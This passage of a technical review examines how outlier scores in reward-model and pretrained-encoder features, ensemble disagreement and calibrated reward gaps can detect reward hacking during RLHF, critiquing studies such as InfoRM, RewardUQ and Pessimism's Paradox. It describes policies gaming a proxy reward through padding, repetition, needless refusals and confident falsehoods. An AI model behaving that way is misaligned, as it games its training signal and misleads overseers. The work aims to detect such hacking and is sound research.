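Equal weights are a reasonable default when nobody knows what the outliers will look like. In an experiment with gold rewards, researchers could instead fit the weights to the reward gap on some prompts and test them on others. A weight near zero for one distance would mean that it adds little to the other.

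### Two apparently conflicting results

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, found that pretrained RoBERTa features detected outliers almost perfectly and that fine-tuning made them worse at it. Their main reference set was 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts sorted by topic. With pretrained features, the Mahalanobis distance separated these posts from seven other datasets with an AUROC of at least 99. One of the seven was RTE, which consists of sentence pairs for testing logical inference. At a threshold that 95% of the posts passed, none of the RTE texts passed with the pretrained score, while 24.8% passed with the best fine-tuned score. Detection generally got worse with longer fine-tuning. With one of the three training methods, the AUROC on RTE fell from 95.5 after one epoch to 91.9 after ten.

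The geometry of the features may explain this. Before fine-tuning, the average vectors of the newsgroup topics were only about 1.5 degrees apart, so the whole reference set formed one tight cluster. After one epoch of ordinary classification training, they were about 91 degrees apart, and texts from other datasets fell into the gaps between the topic clusters.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found the opposite in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They used BERT on CLINC, a dataset of requests to a dialogue system, with unfamiliar kinds of requests as the outliers. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 75.48 to 97.92.

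The type of shift explains most of this conflict. CLINC tests a shift of meaning within one kind of text, while most of the datasets in Uppaal and colleagues' study came from entirely different sources. When they tested new topics within a single news dataset, ordinary fine-tuning also helped, raising the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 55.0 with the pretrained encoder to 87.7.

Ren and colleagues also explain why pretrained features do badly on shifts of meaning. The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum with one term for each independent direction of the feature space. Most directions may be unrelated to the difference of interest, but they all add random variation to the sum. With 768 independent, normally distributed features, for example, the squared distance of an ordinary text averages 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. A text that is 5 standard deviations from the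 mean in one feature and ordinary in the rest averages 792, which is only 0.6 standard deviations higher. With 50 features, the same text would average 74 instead of 50, which is 2.4 standard deviations higher.

Their remedy is the relative Mahalanobis distance:

$$\mathrm{RMD}_k(z) = \mathrm{MD}_k(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z)$$

The first term is the squared distance of the feature vector $z$ from the mean of class $k$, using the within-class covariance. The second is its squared distance from the mean of the whole reference set, using the covariance of the whole set. The outlier score is the smallest value, over all classes, of the first term minus the second. Directions that don't distinguish the classes contribute almost equally to both terms, so their contributions mostly cancel.

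On CLINC, replacing the plain Mahalanobis distance with the relative one raised the AUROC of the pretrained features from 75.48 to 91.98, about three quarters of the improvement from fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the relative distance had no advantage (97.62, against 97.92 for the plain distance). Much of the benefit of fine-tuning on this dataset therefore seems to come from removing irrelevant variation, which the relative distance can partly do without training. So testing a pretrained encoder with only the plain distance may understate how well its features detect outliers.

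The formula doesn't carry over directly to reward models, because a set of reference responses has no classes. If the whole set counts as one class, the two terms are identical and the score is zero for every response. A gold-reward test would need a separate background set, such as responses from many other language models, and the result would depend on which set was used.

The type of shift doesn't fully explain the results either. On a genomics benchmark, the plain distance's AUROC rose to 77.49 early in fine-tuning a BERT model but fell to 55.87 by the end, even though the new classes were a shift in meaning. The relative distance ended at 72.04. A reward model's features may likewise be more useful partway through preference training than at the end, so intermediate checkpoints are worth testing.

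### Which kind of shift reward hacking produces

During RLHF the prompts come from the same source, so the topics stay roughly the same and the main change is in how the policy answers. This resembles a shift of style, which favors the pretrained encoder. But the policy starts as the SFT model, and its early changes are much smaller than the difference between online posts and logic exercises. Separating datasets almost perfectly therefore does not imply that the encoder will detect a policy that has begun to exploit its proxy as reliably.

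The classifier experiments also differ from reward modeling in what the labels depend on. A sentiment label hardly depends on length, so fine-tuning can remove information about length without hurting accuracy. Preference labels depend on many properties of a response, including its length, tone and format. Optimizing a policy tends to change the properties that raise the proxy reward, and the reward model's features must contain information about those. Properties that preference training removed from the features can drift too, but changing them doesn't raise the proxy reward.

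In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence that information about length survives preference training, contrary to what the RoBERTa probes would suggest. They studied five reward models, most of them near the top of current benchmarks. They took correct answers to grade-school math problems, had a language model write longer versions, and subtracted the average last-layer features of the short answers from those of the long ones. Removing the resulting direction from the features reduced each model's length bias without lowering its accuracy. They found similar directions for expressions of uncertainty and for the position of an answer.

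Padding should therefore be visible in both feature spaces. A pretrained encoder represents it as a change in length and style, and a reward model that gives long answers higher scores must represent it in some form. Padded responses may still not get a high outlier score in either space, because preference datasets already contain many long responses. The oldest of the five models scored verbose answers higher, but several newer ones scored them lower, so a policy trained against a newer model might become too brief.

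Repetition is a better case for the pretrained encoder. A response that repeats one sentence twenty times is unusual as text, regardless of human preferences. If the preference data contained few such responses, the reward model may give it features similar to those of a thorough answer. Any advantage of outlier scores from pretrained features should appear on degenerate text like this.

A needless refusal is short and fluent, and it may be almost identical to the justified refusals in the reference set. It is wrong because the prompt didn't call for a refusal. A general-purpose encoder may represent this relation between prompt and response only weakly, as with shifts of meaning, in which case the reward model's features would be better for detecting the error. But if those features clearly separated needless refusals from justified ones, preference training could usually have trained the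 head to penalize the needless ones, and the policy would get little reward for producing them.

Confident falsehoods are probably hard to detect with either kind of features. All five reward models in the study by Fein and colleagues scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it expressed doubt. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed doubt. Optimizing against such a model should train a policy to stop expressing doubt, and a direct wrong answer has the same style as a direct right one. There is little reason to expect a high outlier score from either kind of features here, although the reward gap could be large.

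The pretrained encoder is also prone to false alarms. A policy that starts using bullet points or a different register may move far from the reference set while the proxy still scores it correctly. Chen and colleagues defend rejecting style outliers by arguing that classifiers tend to be much less accurate on them. But a classifier can still be right about some of these texts, and their benchmark counts a detection as correct either way. The other classifier studies score detections the same way. Miao and colleagues instead use a compact latent layer that removes more information so that irrelevant changes don't affect the distance.

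### Larger models and reward models

RoBERTa and BERT are small encoders, while most current reward models derive from much larger generative language models. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, all of them detected texts from other datasets almost perfectly. Shifts in meaning were harder to detect, but larger models did better. On new kinds of banking request, the Mahalanobis AUROC was 89.6 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 95.1 for the largest.

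Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model raised its AUROC on the banking requests to 95.8 and barely lowered it on texts from other datasets, so the trade-off seen in the RoBERTa experiments nearly disappeared. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the conclusions that large language models detect outliers well without fine-tuning and that fine-tuning can improve their detection further.

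However, this fine-tuning was generative, meaning the model kept its language head and learned to write out the class name. When Liu and colleagues replaced the language head with a classifier, distance-based detection was consistently worse, as it had been in the small encoders. They tested this on only one reference dataset, but the classifier is the closest analogue to a reward model, in which a new output layer also replaces the language head. The argument for pretrained features therefore remains plausible for large reward models, though it no longer holds for fine-tuning in general.

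A reward model can also keep its language head. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) starts from the concern that a randomly initialized reward head can distort pretrained features. Its solution is to train a reward head and a language head on the same features:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}$$

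The second term favors features that remain useful for generating text, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The aim was to make rewards more accurate on unfamiliar data, but the generative results for LLaMA suggest that the same features might also give better outlier scores. If so, a single network could replace the two used in the combined score.

Another way to use both networks is to compare probabilities instead of distances. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, divide the probability of a text under a pretrained model by its probability under a version fine-tuned on the reference texts. A high ratio indicates an outlier. With 20 Newsgroups as the reference set and short movie reviews as outliers, this ratio had an AUROC of 100% for Llama 2 7B. The fine-tuned probability alone had an AUROC of 0.8%, far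 worse than chance, because language models assign higher probabilities to shorter texts.

The ratio did worse than the plain probability on text-message spam (86.6 against 96.0). Zhang, Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the deliberate misspellings in spam, since their method assumes that outliers are still ordinary language. Garbled or repetitive responses from an overoptimized policy might violate the same assumption. An ordinary reward model also has no language head, so it gives no probability for a text, but the ratio could be computed for one trained with the combined loss above.

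Two studies from 2026 examine reward model features directly, and their results support different conclusions. *CoRe* (2026) studied the features that feed the reward head of a reward model for generated video. Real and generated videos were almost perfectly separated in these features, and only 1.3% of a sample's nearest neighbors came from the other group. The generated videos extended past the high-reward end of the real ones, into a region where the reward model had no training data. Reward training had clearly not removed the difference between real and generated videos, which counts against the case for pretrained features. But if nearly every generated video is an outlier, the separation alone doesn't identify the ones with the wrong reward.

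*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found the kind of failure that the pretrained view predicts. It compared policies trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, at several strengths of the constraint that keeps a policy close to the starting model. The outlier score was the cosine distance between a response's reward model features and the average features for UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. With each increase in the constraint, this distance fell and ensemble disagreement rose. If the disagreement reflects real errors, the distance ranked the policies in exactly the wrong order. A Mahalanobis distance might have done better because it accounts for how much the reference set varies in each direction, which cosine distance ignores. Only the same test with a pretrained encoder could show whether preference training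 caused the failure.

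## The case that distance in ordinary reward model features misleads

Two groups of researchers doubt that distance in ordinary reward model features can show where the reward is wrong. One still uses distance but trains the reward model to produce more compact features, while the other uses ensemble disagreement instead. Both have to explain why a distance-type score in ordinary features rose with the reward error in the gold-reward experiment of Zhang and colleagues.

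### A reward model with a bottleneck

Miao and colleagues designed InfoRM to address what they call reward misgeneralization. Many different rules can fit the same preference labels, and a reward model may learn one based on features that merely accompany good answers. Their solution limits how much information the latent vector $S$ can hold about the input $X$, the prompt and response together. With $Y$ as the preference label, the objective is

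$$\max\; I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is large when the latent vector predicts the label well. The second term is the information about the input that remains in the vector once the label is known, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for it.

Neither term is practical to compute for text, so InfoRM maximizes a lower bound. The derivation replaces $I(X;S \mid Y)$ with the larger quantity $I(X;S)$, which is in turn at most the average KL divergence between a response's Gaussian and a standard normal distribution. For each preference pair, training then maximizes

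$$\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) - \beta\,\big(\mathrm{KL}_w + \mathrm{KL}_l\big)$$

A latent dimension with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ adds $\tfrac{1}{2}(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2)$ to the KL term. If $m = 0$ and $s = 1$ for every response, the dimension carries no information and adds nothing. For a response with $m = 2$ and $s = 0.5$, it adds about 2.3 nats, or 0.23 after multiplying by $\beta = 0.1$. A reward model that guesses at random has a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.69, so a dimension has to improve the predictions considerably to outweigh this penalty. In the 2024 experiments, $\beta = 0.1$ and 128 latent dimensions gave the best policies.

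The compression doesn't seem to hurt accuracy. In the extended 2025 version, Miao and colleagues report that InfoRM is about as accurate as a standard reward model on held-out data from the training distribution, and 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points more accurate on RewardBench, depending on the language model. But the objective penalizes all information at the same rate, whether it comes from a spurious feature or a real one, so a feature that people don't care about is kept if it predicts their labels well enough.

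### The outlier proportion

The 2024 paper measured outliers with a cluster separation index. It grouped the optimized policy's responses into clusters in the latent space, took the Euclidean distance from each cluster's center to the nearest SFT response, and added up these distances, weighted by cluster size. The 2025 version uses Mahalanobis distance and a significance test instead:

1. Compute each policy response's squared Mahalanobis distance from the SFT responses in the latent space.
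2. If the SFT responses' latent vectors are normally distributed in $k$ dimensions, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. Use it to find the probability $p$ that an SFT response would be at least this far away.
3. Count the response as an outlier if $p < 0.01$. The outlier proportion is the share of policy responses that meet this condition.

With 128 dimensions, squared distances average 128 for SFT responses. The cutoff is a squared distance of about 168, or a distance of about 13. About 1% of the SFT model's responses should be outliers.

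The test detects any change in the distribution, harmful or not. Suppose training shifts every latent feature by half a standard deviation and changes nothing else. Each feature still looks ordinary, but about a third of the responses now exceed the cutoff, because the small shifts add up over 128 dimensions. We can't tell from the chi-squared distribution whether such a shift comes with wrong rewards.

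Two further steps appear only in footnotes. The team applies a "locality-preserving mapping" to the latent vectors, partly to make hacked responses easier to distinguish as outliers. It also filters the data by Mahalanobis distance, keeping only points inside a high-probability ellipsoid, to make the distribution closer to normal. If the filter removes extreme reference responses, it shrinks the reference region. In one dimension, for example, dropping the most extreme 5% of normally distributed data reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.87. A test meant to flag 1% of ordinary responses would then flag about 2.5%.

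### Evidence across models and datasets

Miao and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the reward models on human preferences from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets and ran PPO on a roughly equal mix of prompts from both. These experiments had no gold model, so they used GPT-4 to label which responses were hacked.

The responses that GPT-4 marked as hacked had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the policy's other responses, which stayed close to the SFT responses. This held for all four models on prompts from fifteen datasets. The proportion of outliers was low early in training and later rose sharply for policies that overoptimized. The team tracked this proportion on all fifteen datasets for Llama2-7B, but on only three for the other models.

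This is broad evidence, but the datasets supplied new prompts rather than new training runs. The sixty combinations of model and dataset come from a few trained policies and reward models, so they are not sixty independent tests.

InfoRM was also often a separate monitor, not the proxy. In the clearest cases of hacking, the policy was optimized against a standard reward model and the outlier score was computed in InfoRM's latent space, so the policy had no direct incentive to find responses that were typical in that space. Hacking is harder to detect with an outlier score computed from the proxy's own features, because the policy is searching for responses whose features produce a high proxy reward.

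In a comparison on Llama2-7B with AlpacaFarm prompts, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses from the rest, while the two groups' Euclidean distances overlapped heavily and cosine distances were close to zero for nearly all responses. The hacked responses must therefore differ mainly in directions where SFT responses vary little. The comparison covered only one model and one dataset. Its result is somewhat surprising because the 2024 index used Euclidean distance and still rose when outliers appeared, though that index measured distances from cluster centers to the nearest SFT response instead of from single responses to the mean.

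Stopping training when the outlier proportion rose also gave better policies than a standard reward model with a KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4. On Llama2-7B, subtracting a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from InfoRM's reward during training produced a policy that beat plain InfoRM by 39.2% to 16.3% on harmlessness prompts, with the rest tied, but only by 28.2% to 24.2% on helpfulness prompts. As with the leverage penalty, better policies don't prove that the distance locates individual reward errors.

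### How different the compact score is from leverage

An appendix to the 2025 paper derives this penalty from the same worst-case argument for a linear reward that leads to leverage. The derivation starts from the matrix of differences between chosen and rejected responses. It then assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are independent and that the features average zero, which makes this matrix twice the covariance of SFT responses.

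The derivation's assumption of independence is doubtful because both responses answer the same prompt. Suppose a feature has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between two responses to one prompt. The difference in this feature between the responses then has a variance of $2(1 - 0.9) = 0.2$. The derivation assumes 2, so it overstates tenfold how much information the comparisons provide about the feature's weight. The reward also isn't exactly linear in the latent vector, since InfoRM computes it with a small nonlinear network.

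The derivation shows that InfoRM's distance and the leverage score are closely related. Apart from centering and the choice of reference set, they differ mainly in the feature space they use. The dispute is therefore about whether ordinary reward model features contain too much irrelevant information for a distance to work.

### Do outliers in a standard reward model mark hacking?

Miao and colleagues say that outliers in a standard reward model's latent space "do not reliably indicate reward hacking". They conclude that their score applies only to InfoRM. The 2024 paper made the same claim. If the claim is right, it rules out most of the scores discussed so far, but the evidence for it is weak.

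The claim rests on a pair of two-dimensional plots, one for InfoRM and one for a standard reward model. The standard model's plot is more spread out, and green ovals mark areas where isolated responses aren't hacked or where hacked responses aren't isolated. The plots were made with t-SNE, which places high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbors stay close. It doesn't preserve large distances, so a point at the edge of the plot need not be far from the reference mean in the original space.

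The plots also don't use Mahalanobis distance, which the team recommends. t-SNE usually starts from Euclidean distances, and Euclidean distance failed to separate hacked responses even in InfoRM's space. Mahalanobis distance in the standard model's features might separate them where the plot doesn't. Computing it for the same responses and reporting an AUROC for each space would test this.

The labels are a second weakness. GPT-4 saw a query and a response and decided whether the response showed any of three problems, which the paper describes as excessive caution, off-target responses, and "verbose or repetitive text". For the last problem, the actual prompt covers only severe repetition of similar sentences. GPT-4 did not see the reward, so the label doesn't show whether the reward was wrong. A repetitive answer counts as hacked even if the proxy correctly gives it a low reward, and a fluent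 false answer doesn't count even if its reward is very high.

All three problems change the form or topic of a response, and SFT responses presumably have them less often, so a score based on distance from SFT responses has a good chance of finding them. In the standard model's plot, an outlier without a label could be a false alarm or a response with an error that GPT-4 wasn't asked to look for, and only a gold reward would distinguish the two.

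The extra processing makes the comparison harder to interpret. If the mapping and filter help InfoRM's score, a standard reward model should get the same processing before the difference is attributed to the bottleneck. If both plots show a policy trained against the standard model, the difference could also arise because the standard model was the training target and InfoRM was not. Training a policy against each model and scoring both policies in both feature spaces would separate the effect of the bottleneck from the effect of being the target.

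An experiment in the 2024 paper could have settled much of this. Miao and colleagues built a gold reward model from Vicuna-7B and used it to label comparisons for Pythia proxies with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and one version of the data had 25% of its labels flipped. With a standard 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, the gold reward eventually fell while the proxy reward kept rising, but with InfoRM both kept rising.

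The simulation shows that InfoRM is a better proxy, but it doesn't test the outlier score. The team computed the cluster separation index only in other experiments, which used human preferences and had no gold model, so neither version of the paper reports how InfoRM's outlier score relates to the reward gap. The simulation already has everything such a test needs, including a policy that overoptimizes, except the distances in both feature spaces for its saved responses.

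The case for InfoRM's latent space is currently stronger than the case against ordinary reward model features. Outliers in InfoRM's latent space often coincide with visibly bad responses, but only the plots support the claim that outliers in ordinary features don't.

### Disagreement instead of distance

Reward models in an ensemble can disagree strongly even on inputs close to the training data, where a distance-based outlier score would be low. If several models trained on slightly different data disagree there, the data evidently don't determine the reward for those inputs.

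Disagreement has a blind spot of its own. Suppose reward model $k$ gives a response the reward

$$r_k = r^* + b + e_k$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $b$ is an error that all the models share and $e_k$ is specific to one model. The spread of the rewards depends only on $e_k$. If every model learns from the same labels that confident answers are better, they will all overrate a confident falsehood and agree about it.

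The DPO experiment in *Pessimism's Paradox*, mentioned earlier, is the most direct evidence that distance and disagreement can lead to opposite conclusions. The experiment trained Qwen3-14B at three constraint strengths, then optimized each policy further on GSM8K against the average reward of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models. The true reward was the share of correct final answers, so there was no gold reward model.

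The measure of damage starts from a normalized gap at each training step $t$:

$$G(t) = \frac{\bar r_{\mathrm{proxy}}(t)}{|\bar r_{\mathrm{proxy}}(0)| + \varepsilon} - \frac{\bar r_{\mathrm{true}}(t)}{|\bar r_{\mathrm{true}}(0)| + \varepsilon}$$

Each reward is an average over a batch, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The damage is the area under the positive part of this curve.

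| Constraint strength | Cosine distance from training data | Ensemble disagreement | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | in between | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

The most constrained policy had by far the most damage, so disagreement ranked the three policies correctly and distance ranked them in reverse.

However, three conditions are too few to establish a trend. If damage had nothing to do with the constraint, the three values would still be in increasing order one time in six. The paper reports a perfect rank correlation with $p < 0.05$, which is impossible for an exact test with three points. The differences in distance and disagreement are also small, and the table gives a single value per condition without error bars.

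The damage values are hard to trust because each run's rewards are divided by that run's own starting values. In the least constrained run, the gap reached about −3 million. A run that starts with no correct answers would produce such a number. If $\varepsilon$ is about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, the usual precision limit for 32-bit numbers, a later accuracy of 36% becomes a normalized reward of 3 million. The damage calculation ignores negative gaps, so this value adds nothing to the total, but positive gaps are also sensitive to the starting values. A rise of 1 in the proxy reward counts ten times as much in a run that starts at 0.1 as in one that starts at 1.

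The gap was negative for most of training, meaning that accuracy had grown more than the proxy reward relative to their starting values. This is the reverse of the usual pattern in reward hacking. *Pessimism's Paradox* gets the sign wrong when it interprets the negative gap as evidence that the proxy overestimates performance.

Another problem is that the experiment measured distance on the DPO policies before online optimization began, while the average disagreement summarizes the online stage. The distances therefore don't describe the responses that caused the damage, which may have been farther from the training data. The online stage also penalized moving away from the starting policy, and this penalty grew with the same constraint value, so the three runs differed in more than their offline training.

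The proposed explanation doesn't fit the results well either. Under that explanation, a stronger constraint makes the policy's output less varied, which concentrates responses in a region where the reward models disagree. But the three DPO policies had nearly the same entropy (a measure of output variety), about 0.81 to 0.82. The conclusion of the paper's own proof is also that entropy rises with the constraint, which contradicts the proposition the proof is meant to support.

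The experiment supports only the modest point that being close to the average training example doesn't guarantee a reliable reward, particularly when closeness is measured by cosine distance, which also failed in InfoRM's latent space. It doesn't establish that disagreement is a better guide. The most relevant figure would be the correlation between disagreement and the gap during each run, but the results table describes it only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest".

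### Disagreement and distance on the same benchmark

The contrast between disagreement and distance is less sharp than it appears. Consider an ensemble of linear heads $w_k$ on the same frozen features $e$. The variance of their rewards is

$$\mathrm{Var}_k\big(w_k^\top e\big) = e^\top C e$$

where $C$ is the covariance of the heads' weights. If $C$ is proportional to the inverse of the leverage matrix $M$, the disagreement is proportional to the leverage score. The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* likewise has an uncertainty in the form of a leverage score, with $H$ in place of $M$. Disagreement is a real alternative only when the heads are nonlinear or the ensemble members learn different features.

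*RewardUQ* compares both kinds. Besides the Bayesian head, it evaluates 20 small nonlinear networks on shared frozen features, and eight reward models that each adapt the language model through a small set of extra weights. The remaining method, Monte Carlo dropout, trains a policy with DPO and derives a reward from how much the training raised a response's probability. It repeats this 20 times with randomly chosen features switched off and uses the spread of the rewards as the uncertainty.

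The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the 20 small networks did better after training on UltraFeedback. A distance-type score can therefore compete with ensembles, at least on a fixed benchmark.

The choice of starting network had a larger effect, mainly on the methods with frozen features. An experiment that computes distance in one network and disagreement in another would therefore mix the effect of the method with that of the network. The ranking score also improved by smaller amounts as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

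The study also identifies a problem with ensembles. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix the overall level of a reward model's scores, so ensemble members can score responses at different levels without disagreeing about any preference. Suppose two models give one response rewards of 1 and 0, and another response rewards of 0 and 1. Their rewards differ by 1 on each response. Adding 5 to all of the first model's rewards changes no predicted preference, but the differences become 6 and 4, so the first response now looks more uncertain. *RewardUQ* prevents these offsets with a penalty that keeps rewards near zero. *Pessimism's Paradox* describes only the plain Bradley–Terry loss, so part of its reported disagreement may come from such offsets.

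Besides the ranking score, *RewardUQ* checks whether predicted preference probabilities match observed frequencies (calibration) and whether the upper and lower limits on these probabilities hold. The average calibration error was typically below 0.10, and the limits were rarely far off, but the small networks became unreliable on the largest generic model, which has 32 billion parameters.

Good calibration on a benchmark doesn't carry over to responses selected for their high reward. If 1,000 responses have equal true quality and normally distributed reward errors with a standard deviation of 1, an interval of plus or minus two standard deviations around each reward contains the true value about 95% of the time. But best-of-n sampling picks the response with the highest reward, whose error averages about 3.2, so its interval usually misses the true value.

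A useful warning sign would have to give the selected response a higher uncertainty than the others, which a benchmark of fixed pairs can't test. *RewardUQ* left out reinforcement learning to measure uncertainty quality without the complications of policy training. Its results can help choose candidates for a gold-reward test, but they can't show which candidate would correlate with the reward gap. The ranking score also depends on the width of the intervals, and the study used different multipliers for different methods. A method could rank responses perfectly by their error and still score poorly because its intervals are too wide, although the width wouldn't affect a rank correlation with the reward gap.

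## What counts as reward error, and when the gold model misleads

Testing an outlier score requires a measure of how wrong each proxy reward is. Subtracting the gold reward from the proxy reward gives one, but the difference depends on arbitrary offsets and units, and the gold model also makes errors.

### Why the raw difference is not yet an error

The Bradley–Terry loss only compares responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards leaves the loss unchanged. The constant can differ between prompts, so $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y)+c(x)$ fit the labels equally well. There is no reason to expect the proxy and the gold model to have the same constants.

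These offsets alone can produce a correlation between outlier scores and gaps. Suppose the proxy rates all answers to coding questions 3 points higher than the gold model does, and a pretrained encoder places code far from a reference set that is mostly prose. Answers to coding questions then have large gaps and high outlier scores, even if the proxy ranks every pair of answers correctly.

The proxy and gold rewards also have different units. If the better response always gets the "chosen" label, a proxy that ranks every pair correctly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its rewards. But if 25% of the labels are flipped at random, the better response is labeled "chosen" only 75% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, however large the difference in gold reward is. Two proxies with the same ranking can therefore have very different gaps.

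*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines the gap for a whole policy as its average proxy reward minus its average true reward, and warns that changing the proxy's units or offset changes the gap. It suggests also reporting the two rewards themselves and how much the gap has grown since the starting policy. Subtracting the starting gap removes a fixed offset but not the difference in units. Dividing each reward by its own starting value doesn't solve this, because the result is unstable when that value is near zero, as in *Pessimism's Paradox*.

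### Putting the rewards on a common scale

The simplest remedy is to standardize each model's rewards at every checkpoint, using the mean and standard deviation of that model's rewards on responses from the starting policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) proves that two reward models that differ only by an offset and a positive scale factor become identical after this step. Recomputing the means and standard deviations at each checkpoint would make both models' average rewards zero every time, so the average gap between them could not show overoptimization.

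A single offset for the whole dataset doesn't remove the constants for individual prompts. These constants cancel out when you compare the average gaps at two checkpoints over the same prompts, but not when you compare single responses to different prompts.

Standardized gaps also tend to grow with the proxy reward, even when the kind of response stays the same. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between proxy and gold reward on the starting policy's responses. If the relationship is linear, a response that is $z$ standard deviations above average in proxy reward is on average only $\rho z$ standard deviations above average in gold reward, so its expected gap is $(1-\rho)z$. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $z = 3$, the expected gap is 1.5 standard deviations. Any outlier score that rises with the proxy reward will then correlate with the gap. Leverage may well rise with the proxy reward, since a very high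 reward usually requires large feature values.

Regression removes this effect. Fit a line that predicts gold reward from proxy reward on the starting policy's responses, and define the error of a later response as its predicted gold reward minus its actual one. Gao and colleagues derive the slope of this line for a proxy that equals the gold reward $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$:

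$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

The regression thus accounts for the shortfall that noise alone would cause. The remaining shortfall is closer to the error from unfamiliar responses. The weakness of this method is that it must extrapolate when an optimized policy reaches proxy rewards far above those used to fit the line, as may happen.

*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of reward hacking in legal reasoning models, calibrated on the warm-up phase of training instead. Over the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. After calibration, about 1.1 units of the proxy's gain had no matching gain in true reward. If the policy starts exploiting the proxy during the warm-up, this kind of calibration treats some of the error as normal.

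Another option is to subtract a same-prompt baseline from the optimized response's reward, separately for each model. The baseline is the average reward of several responses to that prompt sampled from the starting policy. This removes the constant $c(x)$ but not the difference in units, so the rewards still need rescaling. A baseline from a few samples is also noisy. If the gap has a standard deviation of 1 across responses to one prompt, a baseline from four samples has a standard error of 0.5. In best-of-n experiments, the pool of responses already provides a much larger sample.

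Counting misordered pairs uses only the proxy and gold rankings, so the scales of the two rewards don't matter. The count for an optimized response is the number of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt that have a lower proxy reward but a higher gold reward. *Whether or Where?* (2026) applies the same principle to best-of-n sampling, comparing proxy rank with true utility within a fixed pool of candidates. However, a slightly overrated response can have the same count as a severely overrated one.

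Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, provide some evidence that rankings are informative enough. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with different shares of flipped labels. Each model in turn served as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of proxy and gold. To measure how much a proxy cost the policy, they computed

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\mathrm{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\mathrm{gold}})-J(\pi_0)}$$

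Here $J$ is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies come from optimizing against the proxy and the gold model with identical settings. If the gold reward rises by 0.3 with the proxy and by 0.6 with the gold model, the ratio is 0.5. The ratio has no units, but it describes a policy rather than an individual response.

With five test responses per prompt, rank agreement between proxy and gold predicted this ratio about as well as the correlation between their raw scores. Rank agreement had a Spearman correlation with the ratio of 0.664 for best-of-n and 0.680 for PPO, compared with 0.663 and 0.685 for raw-score correlation. Ignoring the size of score differences therefore made little difference to the prediction, at least when comparing whole reward models.

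Pair counts also have a simple relation to the gap if independent, normally distributed noise is the only problem. If $d$ is the share of a proxy gain that is also a gain in gold reward, the proportion of correctly ordered pairs is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\sqrt{d}}{\pi}$$

An accuracy of 75% then means that half the gain is real. In the experiments, reward models with similar accuracy overoptimized to very different degrees, so noise can't be the only problem.

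### An example

The choice of remedy can change which response looks worst. Suppose that, on the starting policy's responses, the proxy reward has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the gold reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.5. An optimized policy then answers three prompts, A, B and C.

For the same-prompt baseline, suppose the starting policy's responses to prompt A have a standardized average of −0.5 in proxy reward and 0.5 in gold reward. For prompt B the averages are 0.5 and 0, and for prompt C both are 0. The last column gives the number of misordered pairs out of ten. Bold marks the worst response by each measure.

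| Response | Proxy | Gold | Raw gap | Standardized | Regression | Same-prompt | Misordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2.0 | **5.0** | 1.0 | −0.5 | **2.0** | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | **1.5** | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3 |
| C | 3 | −0.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 | **0.9** | 1.4 | **6** |

Response A has a very high gold score, and the proxy only overestimates its quality. Response C has the smallest raw gap, even though it is the only response worse than the starting policy's average answer.

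To test an outlier score, it seems best to subtract the same-prompt averages from both rewards, then regress gold on proxy using the starting policy's responses. Combining these two remedies removes differences in offset and units, as well as the shortfall caused by ordinary noise. The pair count is a useful second measure. If an outlier score correlates with only one of the two measures, the result may depend more on the scale than on where the proxy is wrong.

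### Overrated and underrated responses

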